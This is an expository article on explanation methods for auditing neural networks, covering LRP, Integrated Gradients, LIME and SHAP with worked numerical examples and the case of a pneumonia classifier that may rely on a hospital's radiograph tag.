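# Explanation methods for auditing AI models: what local, global and concept-level explanations can establish

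## What does an auditor need an explanation to show?

Explanation methods for neural networks, which researchers call explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), are techniques for working out why a trained model gives the answers it does. Some produce a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that counted towards one answer, while others describe what the components inside a model respond to. Developers use these methods to find faults in their models, and auditors use them to check whether a model reaches its answers on acceptable grounds.

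An audit is a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation of whether something meets a standard chosen beforehand. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines audits similarly and distinguishes internal audits, by a company's own team, from external audits, by third parties such as researchers, audit firms or standards bodies. It also distinguishes auditability from explainability, since an auditor can examine the documentation, logs and training data of a model that nobody can explain. An explanation is therefore one piece of evidence among several, and its value depends on the claim it has to support.

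### A classifier and a hospital's tag

For example, a network might estimate from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. The image enters as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, and passes through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron uses adjustable weights to combine numbers from the previous layer into a new number, called its activation on that image. (In image networks, "neuron" usually means a channel, which is one filter applied across the whole image.) The last layer combines the activations it receives into a pneumonia score. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the scores fit the labels. Because no one decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to, there is no record of it to look up.

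Someone with access to the network's internals can also compute a gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the output score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The methods covered here are all post hoc, meaning they explain a finished model. The alternative is a model simple enough to follow directly, such as a short decision tree.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues built classifiers of this kind, with almost seven million weights each, and studied them on 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was much more common in the images from Mount Sinai in New York (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health, or NIH (1.2%). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with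 pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The team then trained a separate network to identify the hospital instead of the disease. It identified 99.95% of the NIH images correctly, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Because the heatmaps came from this second network, they do not show that the pneumonia classifier used the token, though people sometimes retell the result that way. It is reasonable to suspect that the pneumonia classifier did something similar, and an auditor would want to know what it takes to confirm that.

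### Scope and vocabulary

Explanations differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output on one input, while a global explanation accounts for what a model or its components do across many inputs. Explanations also differ in vocabulary. They can refer to input features such as pixels, the network's own neurons, or concepts that people recognise, such as "a tag in the corner".

An explanation's scope (local or global) is easy to confuse with its vocabulary (input features or concepts). *Explainable AI techniques* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), an overview from the digital laboratory of the French data protection authority, divides methods into local ones, which point to characteristics of a particular input, and global ones, which broadly try to link regions of the network to human concepts. This division fits many methods but ties each scope to one vocabulary. *A Framework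 for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) treats scope and vocabulary as separate choices and produces both local and global explanations in terms of concepts. A global explanation can also use input features, for example by averaging pixel or word scores over a whole dataset.

Auditors are also limited by their access to the model. With query access they can only submit inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets them inspect weights, activations and gradients. In the 2025 German white paper *Nachvollziehbare KI*, Samek and Schmid point out that closed commercial models can only be explained with methods that work from inputs and outputs, and that the resulting explanations are not always faithful, meaning they may not match what the model computes.

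| Method | Scope | Vocabulary | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) | One prediction | Input features | White-box: weights and activations |
| Integrated Gradients | One prediction | Input features | White-box: gradients |
| LIME | One prediction | Input features, often grouped into patches or words | Query |
| Meaningful Perturbations | One prediction | Image regions | White-box in its original form: gradients |
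| TCAV | Many inputs of one class | A concept the auditor names | White-box: activations and gradients at one layer |
| Neuron-level methods | Many inputs | Neurons | White-box: activations, sometimes gradients |
| Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) | One prediction, tied to what a neuron does across many inputs | Neurons, illustrated by example images | White-box: weights and activations |

Wojciech Samek, one of the developers of LRP, groups these methods into three historical waves in *New Whitepaper on XAI*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where he is a fellow. In the first wave, researchers wanted to make single decisions understandable, and his example is LRP heatmaps. In the second, they studied the model itself and asked what individual neurons encode. His examples are Activation Maximization, which looks for the inputs that activate a neuron most, and CRP.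 In the third, they seek a systematic understanding of the whole model so that checks can run automatically. His example is SemanticLens, which describes and assesses every component and could test whether a skin cancer model follows the ABCDE rule that doctors apply to suspicious moles. Scope and vocabulary changed together across the waves, which may be one reason people so often confuse the two.

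### Five claims about the tag

An auditor of the pneumonia classifier might want to put any of these in a report:

- The output on this input depended on the tag: this patient's score would have been different with a different tag or none.
- The model generally depends on the tag: the same holds across the patients it will meet in practice.
- The model encodes the tag: its activations contain enough information to tell whether the tag is there.
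- The model uses the tag: that information goes on to affect the score.
- The model does not use the tag: there is no route by which the tag affects the score.

A heatmap that highlights a tag in an image does not prove that the model's output depended on the tag. The output depended on it if the score would have been different had the tag been different, and the direct test is to change the tag and run the model again. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did this for COVID-19 classifiers whose heatmaps often highlighted the markers that tell left from right on a radiograph. They swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of disease rose when the marker came from the positive image and fell when it came from the negative one. Because pasting anything into an image can disturb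 a network, they also swapped random patches of the same size, and the markers had a significantly larger effect.

If the auditor covers the tag and the score doesn't change, a pneumonia classifier could still depend heavily on the hospital, because the rest of the image can reveal where it was taken. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and found that, on average, 35.7 of them were each enough for their hospital-detection network to recognise the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The auditor therefore has to decide whether dependence on the tag or on the hospital matters before choosing what to change.

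Evidence of general dependence must come from many inputs, and the choice of inputs affects the result. The network that scored 0.931 on the pooled images scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Within one hospital, the place of origin doesn't help separate the sick from the healthy, so a test there would miss most of the problem. Zech and colleagues got their best evidence by varying the training data, using sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, always with 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. This is strong evidence, obtained without a heatmap, that such networks exploit the hospital of origin. However, an auditor who receives one finished model can seldom retrain it.

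Testing at a new hospital is more practical. DeGrave and colleagues estimated that the COVID-19 classifiers lost half of their predictive performance there. But even a good result would not have ruled out that a classifier was relying on patient positioning, which differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets.

### Encoding and using

To find out whether a network encodes something, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input and predicts the property in question. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the property is decodable. (Strictly, decodability depends on the kind of probe and the error one tolerates. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) reserves "encoding" for the weaker condition that activations carry any information about the property at all, and gives a case where a probe can recover a quantity's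 size but never its sign.)

A successful probe may be weak evidence of what a network has learned. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, probed a disease classifier for patients' self-reported race and obtained AUCs between 0.78 and 0.80. Probing a network trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and probing one with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. The images contained the information, and almost any network would preserve some of it. A probe for the hospital's tag would need the same comparison before an auditor could conclude that the classifier had learned to detect the tag during training.

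The step from encoding to using is larger still, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the last layer before the output has two neurons. On each radiograph one has the activation d + t and the other d − t, where d measures signs of disease and t is 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it is absent. The output layer adds them:

(d + t) + (d − t) = 2d

Both neurons respond to the tag, but it has dropped out of the score, so the diagnosis does not depend on it. A probe that subtracts one activation from the other still gets 2t and detects the tag without error. Glocker and colleagues describe the general case, in which two tasks share the same features but weight them differently.

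*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* states the point formally. A probe may recover a property M from a model's activations even though, for any two values m₁ and m₂,

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) = P(f(O) | do(M = m₂))

Here f(O) is the model's output on an observation O, and "do" means that someone sets M to a value rather than selecting cases that already have it. The model uses M only if the two sides differ for at least one pair of values.

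Neuroscientists face the same gap. They can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws on that finding to argue that researchers should link what they decode to later states of the network or to its behaviour. One way is to delete the information and see what changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits this approach, known as amnesic probing, with making the distinction between decodable information and information the model uses explicit in research on language models. The original experiments showed that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the task.

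Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, applied a related test to radiographs. They took the activations of six networks, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic, retrained a diagnostic classifier on the remainder and measured the loss in AUC. Probes decoded patients' sex at 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUC by less than 0.001. They decoded heart failure less well, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUC by 0.018, the most of any of the 24 characteristics. Ranking characteristics by how well a probe decodes them would therefore have misled an auditor about which ones most affect diagnosis. Because the team retrained the classifier after each removal, a small loss shows only that diagnosis can do without the characteristic, not that a particular finished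 classifier ignores it.

### The claim that a model does not use something

A hospital about to buy the classifier would most like assurance that it does not use the tag. This is the hardest of the five claims to support, because it is false if the tag can affect the score in any way, and each test checks only some of the ways the tag could do so.

A failed probe can rule out a model's use of information at the layer that feeds the output, but not in single components deeper inside. Glocker and colleagues treat a successful probe as necessary for use, though not sufficient. This is sound at the layer that feeds the output, where they apply it, because a disease score that tracked race would itself work as a probe for race. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines deeper components using a counting task in vision transformers, networks that keep a separate set of activations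 for each patch of an image. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the patches showing the objects, yet overwriting those activations with others changed the answer. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but overwriting the activations changed nothing.

Deleting the information has a similar weakness, because the deletion may be incomplete. After Kim and colleagues had subtracted everything a linear formula could find about sex, a small nonlinear network still recovered it with an AUC of 0.97. An auditor can defend the limited claim that, on a named set of radiographs, swapping this tag for another hospital's changed no pneumonia score by more than a stated amount. The auditor would need a separate test to find out whether the classifier recognises the hospital from the rest of the image.

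## What do the scores of LRP and Integrated Gradients mean?

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and Integrated Gradients are two widely used ways to compute the pixel scores behind a heatmap. Each divides the network's output among the inputs so that the scores add up to a known total. But there are many ways to do this, and whoever runs the method chooses one, often by accepting a software library's default settings.

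A network small enough to work out by hand shows how much the choice matters. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f = h₁ + 2h₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For the input (3, 1), h₁ is 4, h₂ is 2 and the output f is 8. An attribution method assigns a share of the 8 to each input.

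### Passing relevance back through the layers

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP. The method sets the output's relevance equal to its value, then works backwards one layer at a time.

Suppose the relevance R_j of some neuron j is already known. When the network processed the image, each neuron i in the layer below contributed z_ij to neuron j, where z_ij is i's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. Adding up these contributions and a constant, the bias b_j, gives z_j, the number that goes into j's ReLU. LRP gives i the same share of j's relevance as i had in that sum:

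R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Neuron i usually feeds several neurons in the next layer, so its own relevance is the sum of its shares from all of them:

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

In the small network, h₁ and 2h₂ each contribute 4 to the output, so each hidden neuron gets a relevance of 4. The sum inside h₁ is 3 + 1, so h₁ passes 3 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The sum inside h₂ is 3 − 1 = 2, so the shares are 3/2 and −1/2, and h₂ passes 6 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. The final scores are 9 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

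These add up to 8, as the scores in the hidden layer did. Bach and colleagues call this property conservation. It holds when there is no bias, because each neuron's shares then add up to 1. With a bias, the inputs of neuron j receive R_j × (1 − b_j/z_j) in total, and the bias absorbs the rest.

Conservation alone is a weak guarantee. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy. One of their examples conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the output, even inputs that pushed the output in the opposite direction. The "flat" rule splits a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever they contributed. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend it only for lowering the resolution of a heatmap.

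### Why practitioners change the basic rule

The formula above is LRP-0, the basic rule. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proved that in a ReLU network, with biases counted in z_j, LRP-0 gives each input a score equal to its value multiplied by its gradient. Along any path from the output back to an input, each intermediate activation appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. Only the input and the weights along the path remain, and summing the products of weights over all active paths gives the gradient. At (3, 1) the gradient of the small network is (3, −1), and multiplying by the inputs gives (9, −1) again. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derived the same equivalence in a different way.

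LRP-0 therefore has the same faults as the gradient. In a deep network the gradient can change erratically between almost identical images, and the heatmap then looks like noise. Practitioners mostly use one of three modified rules.

The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, or subtracts it if z_j is negative. It is meant for neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron receives contributions of 100 and −99, its sum is 1, and LRP-0 assigns 100 times the neuron's relevance to one input and −99 times to the other. A larger denominator shrinks both shares, so some relevance is lost. Samek and colleagues used an ε of 0.001 in one experiment. With a much larger ε of 1 for both hidden neurons of the small network, h₁ passes on four fifths of its relevance and h₂ two thirds, and the scores become 6.4 and −0.53.

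The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before it computes the shares, which favours inputs that raised the neuron's value. As γ grows without limit, it approaches the positive-only rule, which gives no relevance to inputs that lowered the value. That rule assigns all of h₂'s relevance of 4 to x₁, so the scores become 7 and 1. With γ = 2/3, the scores are 8 and 0.

Samek and colleagues argue that it can be hard to tell whether each pixel helped or hurt in the convolutional layers of an image network, because these layers are deeply stacked and strongly non-linear. They prefer to give relevance to groups of pixels, which they do by favouring positive contributions or discarding negative ones altogether. They suggest LRP-0 only near the output, epsilon for fully connected layers, gamma or positive-only for convolutional layers, and a special rule for the first layer, where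 pixel values can be negative. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest trying positive-only in every hidden layer, partly because it has no parameter to set. The drawback for an auditor is that, when this default explains a positive output, it cannot show that anything in those layers counted against the diagnosis.

### Adding up gradients from a baseline

Integrated Gradients starts from a different fault of the gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has a single input:

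f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. This is called saturation. Once there is enough evidence, a little more or less doesn't change the output, so the gradient no longer reflects the evidence.

The remedy is to choose a baseline x′, such as a black image, move from it to the actual input in a straight line, and add up the gradients on the way. For input i:

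IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance input i moves. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1.

As α moves from 0 to 1, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of the gradient times (x_i − x′_i). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate gives the total change, so

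Σ_i IG_i = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness lets a user add up the scores for a group of inputs. For one molecule in a chemistry model, for example, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%.

Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), so if their sum is not close to that difference, the user should take more points.

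LRP-0 fails to handle saturation in Sundararajan and colleagues' own example, although they credit LRP with also handling it. At x = 2 the ReLU outputs zero, so LRP-0 assigns the entire output to the bias and gives x a score of 0.

In the small network, though, Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives (9, −1), the same scores as LRP-0. The two methods agree because the network has no biases. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses this scaling to prove that the output equals the gradient times the input, summed over all inputs. The gradient also stays the same along the whole line from zero to the input, so averaging it changes nothing. Real networks generally have biases, and the two methods can then give different scores.

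### The choice of baseline

Suppose the auditor chooses (0, 2) as the baseline instead. The output there is 2, so there are only 6 units to divide. Along the line to (3, 1), h₂ is zero for the first half and active for the second. The gradient for x₁ is therefore 1 and then 3, which averages 2. Multiplying by the change of 3 in x₁ gives a score of 6. The gradient for x₂ is 1 and then −1, so x₂ scores 0 even though it affects the output at almost every point on the line, because its effects in the two halves cancel.

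Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. The second condition is needed because an image of a microscope with a tiny, deliberately designed change can also score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly describe that change. For object recognition they use a black image, although they note that random noise also contains no objects. For text they set the numbers representing each word to zero, which does not correspond to any real text.

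A black baseline is a problem for radiographs because the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero for every black pixel, so these pixels score zero however much the network relies on them. Air-filled lung is dark on an X-ray, and a classifier could reasonably treat that darkness as a sign of health. A bright metal token can therefore receive a large score while a dark lung field receives almost none, partly because of the baseline.

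The straight line is not the only mathematically justifiable path either. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the full score of 1 to x₁, which sets the minimum. Shapley-Shubik, a related method from economics, changes the inputs one at a time, averages over all orders, and gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. They also claimed that their method was unique in a certain class, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, showed that it is unique under other sets of axioms. A user who does not insist on those axioms has no reason to rule out the alternatives.

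### One input, three signs

The results for the small network at (3, 1) are:

| Method and setting | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| LRP, epsilon rule (ε = 1 for h₁ and h₂) | 6.4 | −0.53 | 5.87 |
| LRP, gamma rule (γ = 2/3) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 2) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

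If x₂ stood for the hospital's tag, one heatmap would show the tag as evidence for pneumonia, another as evidence against it, and a third as irrelevant. All three are calculated correctly, but each divides the output among the inputs under a different convention, so the scores have a definite meaning only once the convention is stated.

Changing an input shows its effect on the output without relying on any of these rules. Setting x₂ to zero raises f from 8 to 9, so x₂ lowers the output at this input relative to zero. The positive-only rule's score for x₂ has the wrong sign if someone reads it as a prediction about removing x₂. Setting x₁ to zero lowers f by 7, from 8 to 1, although LRP-0 and Integrated Gradients from zero both give x₁ a score of 9.

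No set of scores that adds up to 8 could have matched the effects of removing each input. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 7 and removing x₂ raises it by 1, so the matching scores would be 7 and −1, which add up to 6. The missing 2 comes from the interaction between the inputs, because x₂ lowers h₂ only while x₁ is large enough to keep h₂ active. If a method's scores must add up to a fixed total, they have to include this interaction, so at least one score will differ from the effect of removing that input alone.

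Even two networks with identical behaviour can receive different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed this pair:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP scores the two networks differently even though they give the same output for every input. Whether it does depends on how it treats biases. At (3, 1), both networks output 1. If LRP leaves the biases out of z_j, so that the inputs share all the relevance, the scores are (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. If it includes the biases, the scores are (3, −1) for both networks, and the remaining −1 is assigned to the bias. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives (1.5, −0.5) for both because it uses only gradients of the overall function.

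### Extending LRP to transformers

Large language models and many recent image models are transformers, which contain operations that the rules above do not cover. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and represents each one as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, the new representation of a token is a weighted average of "values" computed from the tokens. To get the weights, the layer compares "queries" with "keys", also computed from the tokens, and applies a function called softmax, which makes the results positive and add up to 1. The layer therefore multiplies two quantities, the weights and the values, that both depend on the input.

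*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation, an operation that rescales each token's numbers, as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its solution for attention, now known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. The method then passes relevance back only through the values, so the scores don't show which tokens led the network to attend where it did.

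Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, sent relevance through the weights as well. They needed a rule for each of the three awkward operations:

- **Products.** Each of the two factors gets half of the relevance. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2 and each factor gets 1. Gradient times input would give 2 to each, twice as much as there is to divide.
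- **Softmax.** Given N zeros, softmax still outputs 1/N for each, so AttnLRP treats part of the output as a hidden bias and lets it absorb relevance. If the inputs are 2 and 0 and only the first output carries relevance, of 1, the first input gets about 0.24, the second gets 0 and the hidden bias takes the rest.
- **Layer normalisation.** Relevance passes through unchanged, as if the rescaling factor were a constant. A direct linear approximation would let a bias term swallow almost all of it.

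Strictly conserving relevance at the softmax works worse than allowing some to be lost. In one example, Achtibat and colleagues explained a language model's answer to a question about how high an expedition climbed on Mount Everest in 1922. AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4 and were highest for the correct token in the text. Two older rules that conserve relevance at the softmax produced scores of up to about 10¹⁵ and heatmaps that resembled random noise.

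Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors is again a convention. LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, also multiply two computed quantities, a signal and a gate that controls how much of the signal gets through. Samek and colleagues report that for standard LSTMs, giving all the relevance to the signal clearly worked better than halving it. The order of multiplication also affects the scores. If a network computes x·y·z by first multiplying x and y, repeated halving gives z half of the relevance and x and y a quarter each. If it multiplies y and z first, x gets half, although the function is the same.

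Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing tokens with a neutral value, once from the most relevant token to the least and once in the reverse order. They then measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. A larger area means that the ranking better separates tokens that matter from tokens that don't. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with the language model LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, Integrated Gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. The second-best method, which combines attention weights with gradients, scored 9.79.

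This is good evidence that AttnLRP ranks tokens well, but the margin over Integrated Gradients may be inflated. Achtibat and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with 20 points, which is the lowest number its inventors recommend and far fewer than the inventors needed for translation. In a vision transformer, the rule for ordinary layers also mattered far more than the new treatment of attention. Replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in CP-LRP raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP, which also used the gamma rule, reached 6.19. The gamma rule's parameter, γ, has to be tuned for each model and dataset.

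AttnLRP needs roughly one backward pass, while removing tokens one by one requires running the model once for each token. AttnLRP also computes a relevance score for every neuron in the same pass.

### Work on transformer LRP since 2025

Some newer papers deal with parts of the transformer that earlier versions of LRP left out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the multilayer perceptrons, the other main component. *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) found that existing LRP methods also ignored the separate positional encoding that gives transformers information about the order of tokens. This broke conservation and lost the relevance from a token's position instead of its content. Two heatmaps labelled "LRP" may therefore cover different parts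 of the same model.

Omissions like this are easy to make when programmers write LRP by hand for each architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which works on the record of operations that standard machine-learning libraries keep to compute gradients. It goes backwards through the record and distributes each operation's relevance once that operation has received all of it. This should make it harder to skip a component by accident, but someone still has to decide how each type of operation divides its relevance.

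Researchers have also found new uses for the scores. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a gradient-times-input form of AttnLRP to transformers that forecast time series, then averages the absolute scores over many inputs to turn local explanations into a global one. Taking absolute scores discards their signs, so an input that raises half of the forecasts and lowers the other half still ranks as important. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to compute token relevance while a model is running, with the aim of reducing false statements by models that handle both images and text.

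*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP scores with the change in output when one input is left out, which is the comparison that matters most for an audit. As we saw with the small network, the two can disagree even when neither contains an error.

### What an auditor has to record

The meaning of an LRP or Integrated Gradients score depends on which model output it explains. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class and then converts the raw scores into probabilities with softmax. Samek and colleagues start LRP from the raw score. If a hospital's tag raised the raw scores for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" equally, it would receive positive relevance for pneumonia even though the probability did not change. Explaining probabilities has a different drawback. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a sigmoid function keeps the output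 between 0 and 1. Measured from a baseline of zero, an input of 100 gets a score of 0.5 if the other input is 0, but only 0.25 if the other is also 100, because the two inputs then share the same rise of 0.5 in the output. The auditor should also note which class the scores refer to, since LRP can start from any class, even one the model did not predict.

For LRP, the record should include the rule used in each layer, the values of its parameters and the treatment of biases. A rule's name and parameter values can mislead on their own, because papers define the parameters differently. For example, a more general form of the positive-only rule weights positive and negative contributions by two numbers, α and β. Bach and colleagues require α + β = 1, whereas Samek and colleagues require α − β = 1, so the same rule has α = 2, β = −1 in the first paper and α = 2, β = 1 in the second. For Integrated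 Gradients, the record should include the baseline, the number of points and the gap between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(x′).

In an experiment with a model that answers questions about images, Samek and colleagues took the absolute values of the relevance scores and blurred them before laying them over the image. This makes a heatmap easier to read, but scores of −1 and 1 look the same.

With these details, someone else can reproduce the heatmap and try another reasonable setting. If the tag's score changes sign under a different rule or baseline, the auditor should not report, based on the heatmap, that the tag counted for or against pneumonia. Even if the sign is stable, establishing whether the prediction depended on the tag still requires a test like DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap.

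## What do LIME and Meaningful Perturbations learn by changing the input?

LIME and Meaningful Perturbations both explain a prediction by changing the input and running the model again, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on radiographs. Researchers call such a deliberate change a perturbation. LIME makes hundreds or thousands of random perturbations and uses the results to give each part of the input a score. Meaningful Perturbations searches for a single perturbation that has a large effect on the prediction while changing as little of the image as possible.

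### How LIME computes its scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input, and it needs only query access. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise. In a text these are words. In an image they are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
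2. Create altered versions of the input by switching random parts off. This means deleting a word or greying out a patch. A list of ones and zeros, z, records which parts are still on.
3. Run the model on each version and note its output f(z).
4. Weight each version by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). D is the distance between the two, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows.
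5. Fit a linear formula g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d by choosing the coefficients that minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², while allowing at most K parts a coefficient other than zero.

The coefficients w₁ to w_d are the scores. The limit K keeps the explanation short enough to read, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to 10 patches for an image. They pick the K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, then fit the formula using only those parts.

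LIME's scores cannot show some kinds of dependence. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is everywhere in the image, so no selection of patches can explain the label. If a pneumonia classifier recognised a hospital by the overall contrast of its radiographs, LIME's scores would not show that either.

### One network, several neighbourhoods

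The small network from the previous section outputs 8 at (3, 1). It has only two inputs, so LIME can try every combination. If "off" means zero, the outputs are:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 8 |
| on | off | 9 |
| off | on | 1 |
| off | off | 0 |

If all four versions count equally, the best linear formula is 0.5 + 8z₁ + 0z₂. Switching x₁ on raises the output by 7 when x₂ is on and by 9 when x₂ is off, for an average change of 8. Switching x₂ on lowers the output by 1 when x₁ is on and raises it by 1 when x₁ is off, for an average change of 0.

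Without the all-off version, the best formula is 2 + 7z₁ − z₂, which matches the other three outputs exactly. Its coefficients, 7 and −1, are the effects of removing each input alone. LIME can match these effects because its scores need not add up to a fixed total.

The kernel width determines where the answer falls between these two cases. If every switched-off input halves a version's weight, the coefficients are 7.67 and −0.33. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that, in general, LIME turns into leave-one-out, which removes one part at a time, as the kernel narrows. The popular LIME software sets σ² to 0.25 for images and 25 for text by default. According to *Regional Explanations* (2026), a good width is hard to find, particularly when there are many features.

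Like the choice of baseline, the choice of neighbourhood affects the explanation. In this case, x₂ looks irrelevant in a wide neighbourhood but counts against the output in a narrow one. An auditor therefore needs to know which altered inputs LIME used to compute a score and how heavily it weighted each one.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint profit among the players. Applied to a model, they work like the Shapley-Shubik method mentioned earlier, averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be switched on. For a set F of inputs, the value of input i is

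φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S and i on) − f(S on) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other inputs. In the small network, x₁ adds 9 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its value is 8. The value of x₂ is 0.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on these values. They proved that no other scores of this additive kind satisfy three conditions together. The scores must add up to the output, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall when a change to the model increases that input's contribution or leaves it the same. They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one replaces the closeness weights with

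π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

Here M is the number of parts, k is how many are on, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from M. The weight is infinite for the all-on and all-off versions, so the formula must match both exactly.

An equally weighted fit gives Shapley values for two inputs, but generally not for more. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when three inputs are all on. Each input has a Shapley value of 1/3, but an equally weighted fit gives each 1/4 and leave-one-out gives each 1. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also found that Shapley weights and LIME's usual weights distribute non-linear effects differently.

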